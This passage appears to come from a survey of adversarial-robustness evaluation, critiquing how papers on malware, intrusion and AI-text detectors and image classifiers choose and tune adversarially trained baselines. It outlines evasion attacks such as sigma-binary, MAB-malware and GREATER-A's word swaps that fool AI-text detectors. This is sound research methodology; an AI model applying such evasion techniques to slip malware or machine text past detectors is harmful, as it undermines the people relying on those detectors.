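The four detectors without adversarial training offer almost no protection here. The best of them, DLA, lowers the attack success rate by 3.55 points at ten changes, and DNN+ does slightly worse than the undefended network. Half of the successful attacks on each of these models needed four changes or fewer.

Four of the rows come close to the two-by-two design: DNN has neither defence, ICNN has the detector, AT-MaxMA has adversarial training, and PAD-SMA has both. At ten changes, the attack success rate against PAD-SMA is 58 points lower than against DNN but 13 points higher than against AT-MaxMA. Comparing PAD-SMA only with the undefended network would therefore show a large gain, even though adversarial training without a detector did better. With no limit on changes, PAD-SMA leads AT-MaxMA by two points.

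Comparing PAD-SMA with AT-MaxMA doesn't isolate the detector's effect, because the two were trained against different mixtures of attacks. A better baseline would be PAD-SMA's own classifier, trained the same way but used without the detector.

The ranking of the other detectors could easily change if they had adversarial training too. ICNN and PAD-SMA use the same kind of detector, but at ten changes ICNN ranks near the bottom and PAD-SMA ranks second. KDE, DLA and DNN+ might improve as much, or not at all.

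AT-MaxMA also flags three times as many harmless apps as DNN, which probably helps it catch some altered malware. But a high false-positive rate can't explain most of its robustness, because ICNN has an even higher rate and resists the attack no better than DNN.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tried an oblivious attack, which ignores the adversarial-example detector. It succeeded 97.91% of the time against ICNN and 3.32% against PAD-SMA. Judged by this attack alone, adversarial training would seem to make the detector nearly unbeatable.

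### How PAD-SMA lost its lead

With no limit on changes, the attack success rate against PAD-SMA had been below 16.55% in earlier tests, but the new attack, σ-binary, raised it to 94.56%. It is tempting to credit the whole rise to a cleverer attack, but most of it appeared when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran older kinds of attack more carefully. They gave each attack 10,000 steps and tuned its settings for each model. These are the success rates with no limit on changes:

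| Attack | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| PGD with $\ell_1$ steps | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| Mimicry | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| PGD with $\ell_\infty$ steps | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| σ-zero | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
| PGD with $\ell_2$ steps | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
| σ-binary | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

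A version of PGD already reached 79.90%, so σ-binary accounts for about 15 of the 78 points. The earlier evaluation may also have differed in other ways, but it underestimated existing methods.

How an attack rounds fractions to yes-or-no features can change its success rate. A gradient-based attack may propose changing a feature from 0 to 0.3, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Earlier attacks rounded these values at 0.5 or at random, which could undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead sort the features by the size of the proposed change and switch them one at a time until the model classifies the app as benign. With this rounding, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against PAD-SMA 36.82% of the time, compared with 8.25% for the better of the two older methods.

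The σ-binary attack uses the same rounding and also tries to keep the number of changed features small. A count has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive number. Each term is zero for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for one that has changed a lot, so the sum is roughly the count. Once the search settles down, the attack varies how confidently it tries to fool the model, to find solutions that still work after rounding.

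The choice of attack also changes the ranking of the hardened models. PAD-SMA is nearly 29 points ahead of AT-MaxMA under Carlini and Wagner's attack but 36 points behind under PGD with $\ell_1$ steps, and the two are two points apart under σ-binary. Adversarially training every baseline is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if the attack used happens to favor one model.

### Why one recipe doesn't suit every baseline

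All eight of those models use neural networks. Many malware detectors use simpler methods, and adversarial training that works for a neural network can ruin them. Bostani and colleagues studied this by training more than 1,000 Android malware models over six months.

Bostani and colleagues used two collections of apps and two sets of features. DREBIN describes an app by 10,000 properties, most of which any one app lacks, while RAMDA uses only 379. The classifiers were a neural network, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary, and a decision tree. They also varied the attack used in training, its budget, and the share of malware it altered. Testing every combination would have required 26,880 models, so they changed a few factors at a time.

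Two of the training attacks, PGD and JSMA, edit the feature list freely. PGD tends to produce inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, and JSMA produces less extreme ones. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, make only changes that a working app could contain. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the model, while EvadeDroid sees only its decisions. The next table gives clean performance as an F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most malware and raises few false alarms:

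| Features and model | Training budget (features) | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, neural network | 50 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| DREBIN, linear SVM | 100 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| DREBIN, decision tree | 70 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| RAMDA, neural network | 90 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| RAMDA, linear SVM | 25 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
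| RAMDA, decision tree | 75 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

PGD training barely lowers the neural network's score, but it lowers the SVM's by 13.5 points on DREBIN and 19.5 on RAMDA, probably because the SVM's flat boundary can only tilt or shift. Moving the boundary to catch one group of altered files changes how the SVM classifies many ordinary ones, and can undo what it learned from earlier attacks.

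A researcher who gave every baseline the same PGD training would therefore weaken the SVM much more than the neural network. Training with PK-Greedy does far less damage, but it doesn't always provide much robustness. On DREBIN, training with either realistic attack gave the SVM and the decision tree much less robustness than it gave the neural network.

Even for neural networks, training against a more realistic attack isn't always better. On DREBIN, training against PK-Greedy raised robust accuracy by 63.6 points under PK-Greedy itself, but by only 0.3 under EvadeDroid. Training against JSMA, which ignores what a real app can contain, raised it by 59.3 and 48.4 points respectively. Of the two feature-space attacks, JSMA and PGD, the more aggressive one wasn't consistently better for training either. Models trained against JSMA were more robust than those trained against PGD in 120 of 240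 comparisons.

Training every baseline against the same attack with the same budget can be unfair. It would be fairer to use validation data to choose the attack, its budget and the share of altered files separately for each model, with a similar amount of tuning. If a linear model still performs much worse on unaltered files after adversarial training, the paper should report its results both with and without that training.

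Bostani and colleagues also criticise four common assumptions about robustness tests. One is that robust accuracy alone shows how well adversarial training worked. They prefer to compare the gain with the room for improvement:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

Here $R_h$ is the hardened model's robust accuracy in percent, and $R_v$ is the same model's robust accuracy with ordinary training. A model that improves from 10% to 55% and one that improves from 60% to 80% both score 50, since each has closed half the gap to 100%. The measure is useful for comparing training methods across models, but it would be a poor guide to which detector to install, because it scores these two equally even though one has 80% robust accuracy and the other 55%.

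An attack that uses full knowledge of the detector isn't always the most dangerous. EvadeDroid often beat PGD-trained neural networks more easily than PK-Greedy did, although it uses much less knowledge, because the two attacks can make different edits to an app. PK-Greedy therefore isn't the strongest attack available to someone with full knowledge, who could also run EvadeDroid.

Researchers also assume that repeating experiments makes robustness results reliable, but Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random seeds instead in large studies, where repetition is impractical. Fixing the seeds makes a result reproducible, but the result can still be due to chance. On RAMDA, the PGD-trained decision tree had 58.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 50 features, 18.8% at 55, and 49.2% at 60. Repeating those three runs would help show whether robust accuracy is really that low at 55. When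 a study compares only a few models, repetition is practical and the better choice.

The fourth assumption, that an attack is realistic if the altered malware still works, can fail because the defender may be able to strip out the added material before classification. For example, defenders can remove unused entries from an Android app's manifest file. Training a baseline against such an attack prepares it for a threat that simple cleaning could remove.

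### Retraining once or repeatedly

Tree-based models have no gradients for PGD to follow, so malware researchers often harden them by retraining. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise Windows malware. The attack, MAB-malware, tries different edits to a program, such as appending harmless content or renaming a section, and keeps only those needed to evade detection.

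The first forest had ordinary training. For the second, Jurečková and colleagues attacked the ordinary forest once, added the successful altered files to the training data, and retrained it. They trained the third with a procedure that they call bilevel optimization:

1. Attack the current forest and collect the altered files that get past it.
2. Add these files, labelled as malware, to everything collected in earlier rounds.
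3. Train the forest again on the original data and all the altered files.
4. Repeat until the attack finds little or nothing new.

They did this separately for three malware families. In the final test, MAB-malware attacked each finished forest afresh:

| Malware family | Evasion, ordinary training | Evasion, retrained once | Evasion, bilevel | Altered files from the first round | Altered files from all rounds |
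|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130 | 278 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128 | 371 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155 | 465 |

A single round of retraining can achieve little, as it lowered DCRat's evasion rate by only six points. (According to the paper's text, the rate rose slightly, but the paper's results show the fall.) A new detector could appear 90 points better than the retrained forest without being any better than a forest trained in several rounds.

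Bilevel optimization is best understood as adversarial training for a model without gradients, rather than an alternative to it. It has the same nested structure as the training problem of Mądry and colleagues. The main differences are that the attack runs between full retrainings instead of on every batch, and that the forest keeps all earlier altered files. It would make a good baseline for papers on tree-based malware detectors.

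The repeated attacks may not be the whole cause, because the bilevel forests also had two to three times as many altered files to learn from. Jurečková and colleagues could test this by generating 465 altered DCRat files against the original forest and retraining once on all of them. If the retrained forest still failed, the repeated attacks would be the likely explanation.

The test sets are also small. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples, and the percentages imply that each test set had only about 50 malicious files. The difference between 6.25% and 0% for Mokes appears to be three files out of 48, which could easily be chance, but the difference for DCRat is 45 files out of 50, which is very unlikely to be chance.

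The paper also reports that the bilevel method raised the average number of queries needed for a Strab file to evade detection from 31 to 3,118. But an evasion rate of 1.89% suggests that only one file evaded the forest, so the second average is probably that one file's count. MAB-malware was the attack used in both training and testing, so the claim of "near-total immunity" applies only to that attack.

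### Intrusion detection and a third label

An intrusion detector classifies records of network traffic as normal or malicious. In Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, adversarial training appears to lower the average attack success rate across such detectors from 0.56 to 0.25. The paper calls this a reduction of 44.46%, but the arithmetic gives a larger one:

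$$\frac{0.56-0.25}{0.56}\approx 55\%$$

About 45% of the successful attacks remain, so the paper has probably confused the share remaining with the share eliminated. Its abstract also gives a different starting attack success rate, 0.41, but the detailed results fit 0.56 much better. Average recall on malicious traffic falls from 0.87 to 0.67 when 205,224 altered records are added to the 230,879 ordinary malicious ones in the test set, which implies an attack success rate of about 0.55.

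A more serious problem with the comparison is that the models differed in their task as well as their training data. The undefended models chose between two labels, "normal" and "attack", while the adversarially trained models had a third, "adversarial", for malicious records that an attack had altered.

The extra label could make the hardened models look better or worse. They can score better by recognising traces of particular attack programs. Such traces exist, because a separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight attacks had altered a record, but a different attack might leave none of them. Splitting the malicious records between two labels can also help an attacker. If a model gives a record a probability of 0.40 for normal, 0.35 for attack and 0.25 for adversarial, it labels the record "normal", even though the two malicious labels have a combined probability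 of 0.60.

Alatawi could separate the two changes by training the same models on the same altered records, labeled "attack". Comparing the two-label models trained with and without these records would then show what the training contributed.

The paper's proposed defence is an ensemble, a group of models that decide together. It uses LGBM, a method based on decision trees, together with the altered training data and the third label. Its attack success rate is 0.03. Alatawi compares models by a Robustness Index:

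$$\text{RI}=\frac{BA_R+F1_R-\text{ASR}+1}{3}$$

$BA_R$ is the average accuracy across the classes, $F1_R$ is the average F1 score across them, and ASR is the attack success rate. The test data for the first two include altered records. The average undefended model scores 0.68 and the proposed ensemble 0.98, but much of this gap comes from the choice of LGBM. The paper's results for an undefended LGBM imply an attack success rate of about 0.25, the same as the average for the adversarially trained models, and an index of about 0.85:

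| Model | Robustness Index | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Average undefended model | 0.68 | |
| Undefended LGBM | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| LGBM with adversarial training and third label | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Proposed LGBM ensemble | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The ensemble therefore contributes about a tenth of the headline gain. The split is approximate because the index averages over two classes for some models and three for others. The single hardened LGBM is still the right baseline for the ensemble because it has the same labels and the same kind of training. The paper also tests ensembles of undefended models, and attacks on these succeed at rates between 0.52 and 0.60. Beating them by a wide margin is little evidence of the value of combining models.

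Average success rates also hide large differences between attacks. PGD's success rate was 0.98 against the undefended ensembles and 0.05 against the adversarially trained models. But one version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained models (0.39) than against the undefended ensembles (0.09).

All the altered records came from attacks on one undefended neural network. Alatawi used some of them to train and others to test the hardened models, and never attacked those models directly. Alatawi describes this as a test of transferred attacks. That is a legitimate threat model, but the test is much easier for the defender than the one in which the DCRat forest failed after one round of retraining. The results don't show how the ranking would change if an attacker targeted each hardened model.

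### AI-generated text

Nearly all the models in one 2025 comparison of AI-text detectors had some protection against attacks, so the quality of that protection matters more than its presence. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GREATER, a training method that updates an attacker (GREATER-A) and a detector (GREATER-D) together.

The attacker, GREATER-A, has no access to the detector's internals, so it uses another language model to estimate which words matter most. It replaces these one at a time until the detector classifies the text as human-written, then restores any original words it can without spoiling the attack. The detector, GREATER-D, trains on the original and altered texts, and GREATER-A adjusts in response.

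The comparison includes one undefended detector and ten defences. Six of the defences enlarge or disturb the training data, and Li and colleagues class the other four as adversarial training. Most use the same small language model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, but OUTFOX relies on a commercial one. The table gives average attack success rates for 11 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and misspellings, for five existing attacks that search for weaknesses in the detector, and for GREATER-A:

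| Detector | How it was hardened | Altered text | Five existing attacks | GREATER-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | not at all | 33.8% | 60.1% | 96.6% |
| EP | edited texts in the training data | 26.4% | 52.0% | 87.1% |
| PP | paraphrases in the training data | 24.4% | 51.6% | 84.3% |
| CERT-ED | random deletions | 14.7% | 8.6% | 62.2% |
| RanMask | randomly hidden words | 17.3% | 13.6% | 63.6% |
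| Text-RS | changes to numerical word representations | 22.0% | 15.1% | 75.3% |
| Text-CRS | random replacements, insertions, deletions and reordering | 19.0% | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| VAT | small numerical changes that shift the prediction | 34.3% | 52.7% | 89.3% |
| TAVAT | similar changes, adjusted for each token | 35.1% | 70.1% | 85.0% |
| RADAR | a paraphrasing model trained alongside it | 17.1% | 11.3% | 71.0% |
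| OUTFOX | attacked examples in the model's prompt | 6.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GREATER-D | word replacements from GREATER-A | 1.8% | 5.7% | 46.1% |

GREATER-D has the lowest average in every column. The paper's headline claim is that GREATER-D lowers the attack success rate by 0.67 points compared with the best earlier defence. This understates its lead, because the figure subtracts GREATER-D's average over all the tests, 5.53%, from OUTFOX's average over altered text alone, 6.20%. On altered text, GREATER-D leads OUTFOX by 4.4 points. Across all the tests, it leads CERT-ED, the best of the other defences tested on everything, by 10.1 points.

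It is harder to tell how much of the lead comes from GREATER's particular design, because GREATER-D was the only detector in the comparison trained against GREATER-A. GREATER-D leads CERT-ED by 16.1 points under GREATER-A but by only 2.9 under the five existing attacks, and the smaller lead is fairer evidence of general robustness.

A more direct baseline would be the same detector trained in the same way against an existing word-replacement attack. VAT and TAVAT are poor substitutes because they change the numbers that represent the text instead of the words. On altered text they did no better than the undefended detector, and TAVAT did ten points worse under the existing attacks. A reader who saw only the label "adversarial training" would expect both baselines to be much stronger. Li and colleagues took TAVAT's settings from its original paper, so better tuning might have helped.

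Another experiment in the paper suggests that the basic approach matters more than having a very strong attacker. Li and colleagues varied the number of queries that GREATER-A could make during training. Paraphrasing fooled the undefended detector 70.58% of the time, compared with 10.80% for the detector trained with the fewest queries and 3.45% for the one trained with the most, so even the lowest setting gave most of the improvement. GREATER-D also uses label smoothing, which could account for a little of the difference if the other detectors did not use it.

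Li and colleagues applied CERT-ED to seven other language models and tested them with paraphrases. CERT-ED lowered the attack success rate for five models but raised it from 22.95% to 29.37% for DeBERTa Base and from 30.21% to 34.66% for RoBERTa Large. GREATER-D lowered the rate for all seven. All these results measure only how often altered machine-written texts escape detection, so a fair ranking also needs matched false-positive rates.

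The simplest defences did very well on the attacks they had trained for. EP, which trained on edited texts, let through 4.58% of such texts, compared with 8.85% for GREATER-D, but it let through 54.65% of paraphrased texts. RADAR, which trained against a paraphraser, let through only 2.08% of paraphrases, the best result in the comparison. However, it let through 41.52% of the texts in one test with typing errors.

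In the 2025 shared task based on the RAID benchmark for AI-text detectors, entrants could train on the same attacks the organisers used in testing. A high score is good evidence that a detector can handle known attacks. But the ranking may also depend on how much each team used the attacked texts in training, so it isn't enough to show which design was best.

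## What reviewers have asked for

Before a paper appears, conference reviewers can ask its authors to change the baselines. Some reviewers ask for a missing baseline, some for a stronger one, and some for a fairer comparison when one side had more computing power, more data or better settings. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of papers it accepts and the authors' responses, so readers can see how some of these requests turned out.

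This older evidence comes mainly from four papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2019 and 2020, and it is mostly about images. We therefore can't tell from it how often a poor baseline leads to rejection, or what reviewers of malware and AI-text detectors ask for.

More recent review scores can also be less useful for judging whether a response changed a reviewer's mind. ICLR (2026), another large machine-learning conference, reports that someone exploited its reviewing software during the discussion period and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the authors had responded.

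### Missing baselines

The NeurIPS reviews of *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) include an objection to an undefended baseline. The paper builds on SimCLR, which pre-trains a network without labels by training it to produce similar internal features for differently altered copies of the same image. Its method, ACL, adds attacked copies to this pre-training. A second stage then trains the network on labelled images.

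One reviewer called the results "somewhat trivial" because the paper mainly compared ACL with SimCLR, whose pre-training involves no attacks. The reviewer asked for a comparison with supervised defences such as TRADES, or for those defences to be used in the labelled stage.

The authors replied that SimCLR was only a simple reference point, that their main comparison was with an earlier method that already included attacks in pre-training, and that their labelled stage already used TRADES. They also tested both pre-training methods against two more types of attack, where ACL had robust accuracy of 46.65% and 61.70%, compared with 43.14% and 58.56% for the earlier method. The reviewer raised the score to 7, an accept, and the NeurIPS meta-review, which explains the decision, praised the response.

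The reviewer was right that beating SimCLR proves little, but the paper already had a better baseline. The reply to another reviewer, who had asked for results on other networks, included an even more useful comparison. On a wide network, TRADES alone reached 55.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ACL pre-training followed by TRADES reached 56.72%. The 1.26-point difference isolates the effect of pre-training, though part of it could be chance because the response gives no repeated runs.

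The evidence for ACL was stronger when labels were scarce. With labels for only 1% of the images, its results fell by about 1%, while those of other methods fell by 13% to 30%. The same reviewer asked for more comparison methods in this setting. The authors instead explained the result by reporting that the network guessed the missing labels with 86.73% accuracy after ACL pre-training, compared with 46.75% after another pre-training method.

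*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) lacked an adversarially trained classifier as a baseline, according to its NeurIPS reviews. The paper proposes an adversarial-example detector that checks for two properties of unaltered images, one being their closeness to a decision boundary. A reviewer noted that the results were below those of robust networks like Mądry and colleagues', and doubted the method's practical significance. The reviewer conceded that the comparison was inexact because detection and robust classification are different tasks.

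The reviewer may have conceded too much. If both systems faced the same perturbation budget, the detector had the easier task, so a lower score than the classifier's counts against it. Tramèr's theorem, which would have justified comparing the detector with a classifier tested at half the detector's budget, came two years later.

The reviewer also asked for more attacks aimed at the detector itself, and another reviewer asked what would stop an attacker from altering an image repeatedly until it passed. The authors maintained that an altered image can't have both properties at once, even under an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented this defence and twelve others.

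### Weak baselines

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) changes the inner attack of adversarial training. The attack learns a distribution of harmful changes to each image instead of searching for a single one, and an entropy term encourages variety among them.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers' one criticism was that the paper didn't compare its method with the best standard adversarial training. But only one of the four individual reviews makes this criticism. The paper already included PGD training and TRADES, and that reviewer objected that the PGD baseline scored below published results. One example was the early-stopping study by Rice and colleagues, which the reviewer said reached 56% robust and 87% clean accuracy on a smaller network.

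The authors supplied the stronger comparison in their response, and the meta-review strongly encouraged them to include it in the final paper. They also reported standard deviations. The reviewer would have preferred 95% confidence intervals but raised the score by one.

Another reviewer questioned the entropy term because the network trained without it seemed to do about as well in one of the paper's experiments. Since this objection concerns one component of the new method, addressing it requires an ablation, which the paper had partly provided, rather than an adversarially trained baseline.

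The weak PGD baseline was fairly easy to spot because many papers report results on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Weak baselines are usually harder for reviewers to spot in malware papers, because studies use different apps, features and attacks. Even on images, reviewers can miss a weak baseline, as they did with the one Carlini criticised in the Sabre paper.

Reviewers also have to check how a baseline was tuned. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) compare adversarial training with 1NN, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. Their main example of adversarial training is TRADES, whose results depend heavily on its settings.

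Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as dogs against frogs. They tested TRADES with its recommended settings and with the best of 600 settings for each problem. They also trained a version against two kinds of attack, one limited to 8/255 per pixel and the other to a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length of 1.74:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 per pixel | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ limit of 1.74 |
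|---|---|---|---|
| 1NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| TRADES, tuned for each problem | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, trained against both attacks | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |

With the recommended settings, TRADES appears no better than 1NN against the attack it was trained on, but after tuning it is nearly 15 points ahead. A reviewer who asked only whether the paper included TRADES would have missed that difference.

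1NN's advantage is in the last column. Hagai and Weiss describe these changes as only slightly different from the ones TRADES trained on, but the test is considerably harder. An image of 3,072 numbers that each change by 8/255 moves a distance of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

The $\ell_2$ limit allows every change that the pixel limit allows, and many others. A baseline trained only within the pixel limit is at a disadvantage under the $\ell_2$ limit, so the version trained against both attacks is the fairer baseline, though it still trails 1NN by 24 points.

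But that version may not have had good settings. On two-class MNIST problems, its robust accuracy within the pixel limit was 5.8%, compared with 97.1% for tuned TRADES. The $\ell_2$ limit on MNIST was 8.4, and Tramèr points out that an attacker with a budget of 8.9 can usually turn one digit into another, so training against changes this large could easily fail.

Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. 1NN was more robust than almost all of them within the $\ell_2$ limit, even though some had far more training data, including one trained on 50 million synthetic images. But Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1NN for classifying images, because its clean accuracy is too low.

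### Unequal compute and settings

NeurIPS reviewers of *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) questioned whether the new method and its baseline were compared under equal conditions. Feature scattering attacks a whole batch of training images together, pushing their internal features as a group away from those of the original images. The authors designed the attack to work without labels so as to avoid label leaking, in which an attack that uses the correct label leaves traces of it in the altered image and the network learns to recognise those traces.

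One reviewer, who leaned towards rejection, pointed out that each step of this attack takes more computation than a PGD step, so the new method would have an advantage over PGD training if both used the same number of steps. The authors replied that they used one step, while PGD training typically uses seven.

That reply is convincing but incomplete. Six fewer steps should save more time than the extra calculation takes, but the authors gave no training times. A complete comparison would also include the number of epochs.

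The same reviewer asked for a simpler baseline that avoids label leaking, such as PGD training without the true labels. The authors ran a version that pushes each image towards a randomly chosen label. Under a 100-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, its accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary PGD training and 60.6% for feature scattering. The new baseline reduced feature scattering's lead from 15.2 points to 12.1, so label leaking could explain only a small part of the original lead.

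A third reviewer noticed that feature scattering used unusually heavy label smoothing, with a setting of 0.5, and asked how PGD training would do with the same smoothing. The authors tested both methods, apparently with a 100-step PGD attack:

| Label smoothing | PGD training | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% | 35.3% |
| 0.1 | 46.4% | 56.2% |
| 0.2 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.1% | 68.4% |
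| 0.8 | 47.4% | 69.7% |

Label smoothing of 0.5 adds 1.3 points to the baseline and 33.1 to feature scattering, so the baseline's lack of smoothing doesn't explain the method's lead. But without smoothing, feature scattering is 9.5 points worse than PGD training, so the lead depends on combining feature scattering with smoothing. The authors had expected this, reasoning that their attack spreads out the features and the labels should be spread out to match.

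Heavy smoothing could also have made the attacks less effective, and the reviewers had other reasons to suspect that the attacks were weak. Transferred attacks, which use images altered to fool an undefended network, appeared to work slightly better against the new defence than a direct attack did, which usually means that the direct attack is failing. The authors explained that they had entered some of the direct results in the wrong table. The corrected accuracy was about 89% under the transferred attacks, well above the accuracy under direct attack.

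This explanation changed two reviewers' minds. One raised the score from 5 to 7, partly because the authors had promised to release their code, and the other, who had leaned towards rejection, switched to acceptance.

A reviewer found it suspicious that accuracy was 8 points lower with Carlini and Wagner's loss than with the usual one, because the two give similar results after 100 steps for most robust models. The authors replied that the gap was smaller under stronger attacks, but it was still 7.6 points with 1,000 steps. They had also added a gradient-free attack, which left accuracy at 89.9%. PGD had already reduced accuracy to below 70%, so this attack was far too weak to be reassuring, and a reviewer asked for better ones.

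Another reviewer found a mistake in how the response combined repeated attacks. The authors had run the attack five times and reported the run with the lowest accuracy, but an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in all five runs. If two runs each fool the model on 40% of the images, accuracy is 60% in either run but could be as low as 20% against an attacker who can use both.

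Feature scattering became a baseline the following year, when Dong and colleagues compared their method with it. NeurIPS reviewers of their paper noted that feature scattering struggled under some attacks. One reviewer asked whether those attacks had existed when feature scattering was new. If not, the newer defence might look more robust only because Dong and colleagues knew about attacks that feature scattering's inventors couldn't have prepared for. Someone choosing between the two defences today should still test both with every known attack. Predicting which will withstand future attacks is harder. The reviewer wasn't fully persuaded by the response on this point but still recommended acceptance.

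### When reviewers expect too much

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, argues that reviewers reject sound defences with modest claims. He wrote the essay after he, Tramèr and others circumvented the thirteen defences. In his view, reviewers accepted a defence only if it claimed very high accuracy under every threat model, and any paper with such strong claims was wrong. He writes that good papers that assumed a more restricted attacker "never get accepted at conferences."

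He distinguishes a restricted threat model from a restricted test. Authors may limit what the attacker can do, if the limits are realistic, but they can't choose which attack to face within those limits.

Carlini blames a shortage of expert reviewers for some of the broken defences that conferences accept. Recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, so a few were likely to reach only reviewers who couldn't judge the evaluation. He also thinks authors have little reason to attack their own work thoroughly, since a successful attack would leave them with a negative result that nobody would publish.

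The thirteen broken defences support his claim that reviewers accept overstated results. His claim about rejected papers is harder to check because he names none, and he was describing the situation in early 2020.

The incentive he describes applies to baselines too. Tuning an adversarially trained baseline takes time and can only reduce the gain authors report. If reviewers also expect every method to beat that baseline, authors have even more reason to leave it weak. Reviewers would do better to require the comparison but not a win, at least when authors claim only that their method needs less compute or suits a restricted threat model.

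Researchers can sometimes fairly object that a reviewer's request would take too much computation, but some forms of adversarial training need less. One variant that Ghamizi and colleagues recommend testing, FREE, saves time by using the same gradient calculation to alter the images and to update the network.

A small gain over a strong baseline doesn't always prevent acceptance. ACL reported to its reviewers a gain of only 1.26 points over TRADES on the wide network, and NeurIPS accepted the paper, which also had stronger results with few labels.

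## What a fair protocol requires

The baselines a paper needs depend on what it claims, so researchers should settle the claim before they train anything. Four common claims need different models:

| Claim | Models needed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| "This component adds robustness" | The same model with and without the component, both adversarially trained | Robust accuracy |
| "This system beats the best available" | The most robust published systems for the same threat model, and a well-tuned standard model with adversarial training | Robust accuracy under the strongest attack known for each system |
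| "Detectors in use are fragile" | The detectors as people use them, with their usual thresholds | Detection rate before and after the attack |
| "Robustness is cheap" | The robust model, and an undefended one with the same architecture and data | Clean accuracy, false positives and training time |

The rule for components comes from Ghamizi and colleagues, and the rule for easily obtained robustness comes from Bunzel. The other two are inferred, although part of the rule for beating the best available system comes from Carlini and colleagues. They want each earlier defence to be judged by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. If a paper reported 99% and a later attack cut that to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

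If the finished system doesn't use adversarial training, both models in the component comparison should go without it too.

Researchers who claim that a model gained robustness with little loss of clean accuracy need to compare it with an undefended model of the same architecture, because average losses are a poor guide. Bunzel could match 41 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track to such a model, and their losses in clean accuracy ranged from 2.2 to 15.8 percentage points.

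### What to hold equal

Some of the advice on equal conditions comes from the related field of backdoor defence. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. In *SoK*, a review of defences against them, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) recommend that authors either use default settings for every method, including their own, or give every method the same tuning effort.

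The next table adds rules from other researchers. Where no source states a rule, the last column gives the results that suggest it:

| Condition | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Give the attacker the same goal, knowledge and budget against every model | Carlini and colleagues |
| Training attack and budget | Train every model for the budget used in the test, but allow different attacks if one of them ruins some models | Inferred from Bostani and colleagues' malware results |
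| Data | Use the same original, extra and synthetic data, altered in the same ways | Ghamizi and colleagues, extended by inference to extra data |
| Architecture | Change only the component under test, and if it makes the network larger, also try a larger baseline | Inferred from Mądry and colleagues' failures with small networks |
| Compute | Allow every model the same total training cost | Ghamizi and colleagues |
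| Tuning | Allow the same number of trials, scored on attacked validation data | Abad and colleagues for equal effort; the scoring is inferred from Pang and colleagues |
| Checkpoint | Keep the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation data | Inferred from Rice and colleagues |

Most of these rules apply to claims about a component. Complete systems may differ in architecture and data, because a buyer is choosing those too, but the comparison still needs the same threat model and equally thorough attacks.

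If a new method doubles the compute per epoch, training the baseline for twice as long would match the compute but could make the baseline worse, because adversarially trained networks overfit. It would be fairer to let the baseline use the extra compute for more steps in the inner attack or more tuning, and keep whatever works best on validation data. Researchers who train an existing network further should also measure the effect of the extra training alone. Of the nine papers in Ghamizi and colleagues' sample that did such training, only two included that check.

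Comparing methods at their default settings can favor the newer one, because its developers have often chosen its defaults while testing on the same datasets, while an older method's defaults may come from a different problem. Tuning all methods equally is safer, provided that the tuning score includes accuracy on attacked examples. Clean accuracy alone can hide a poor setting, as it did for weight decay in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

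### Attacking the baselines too

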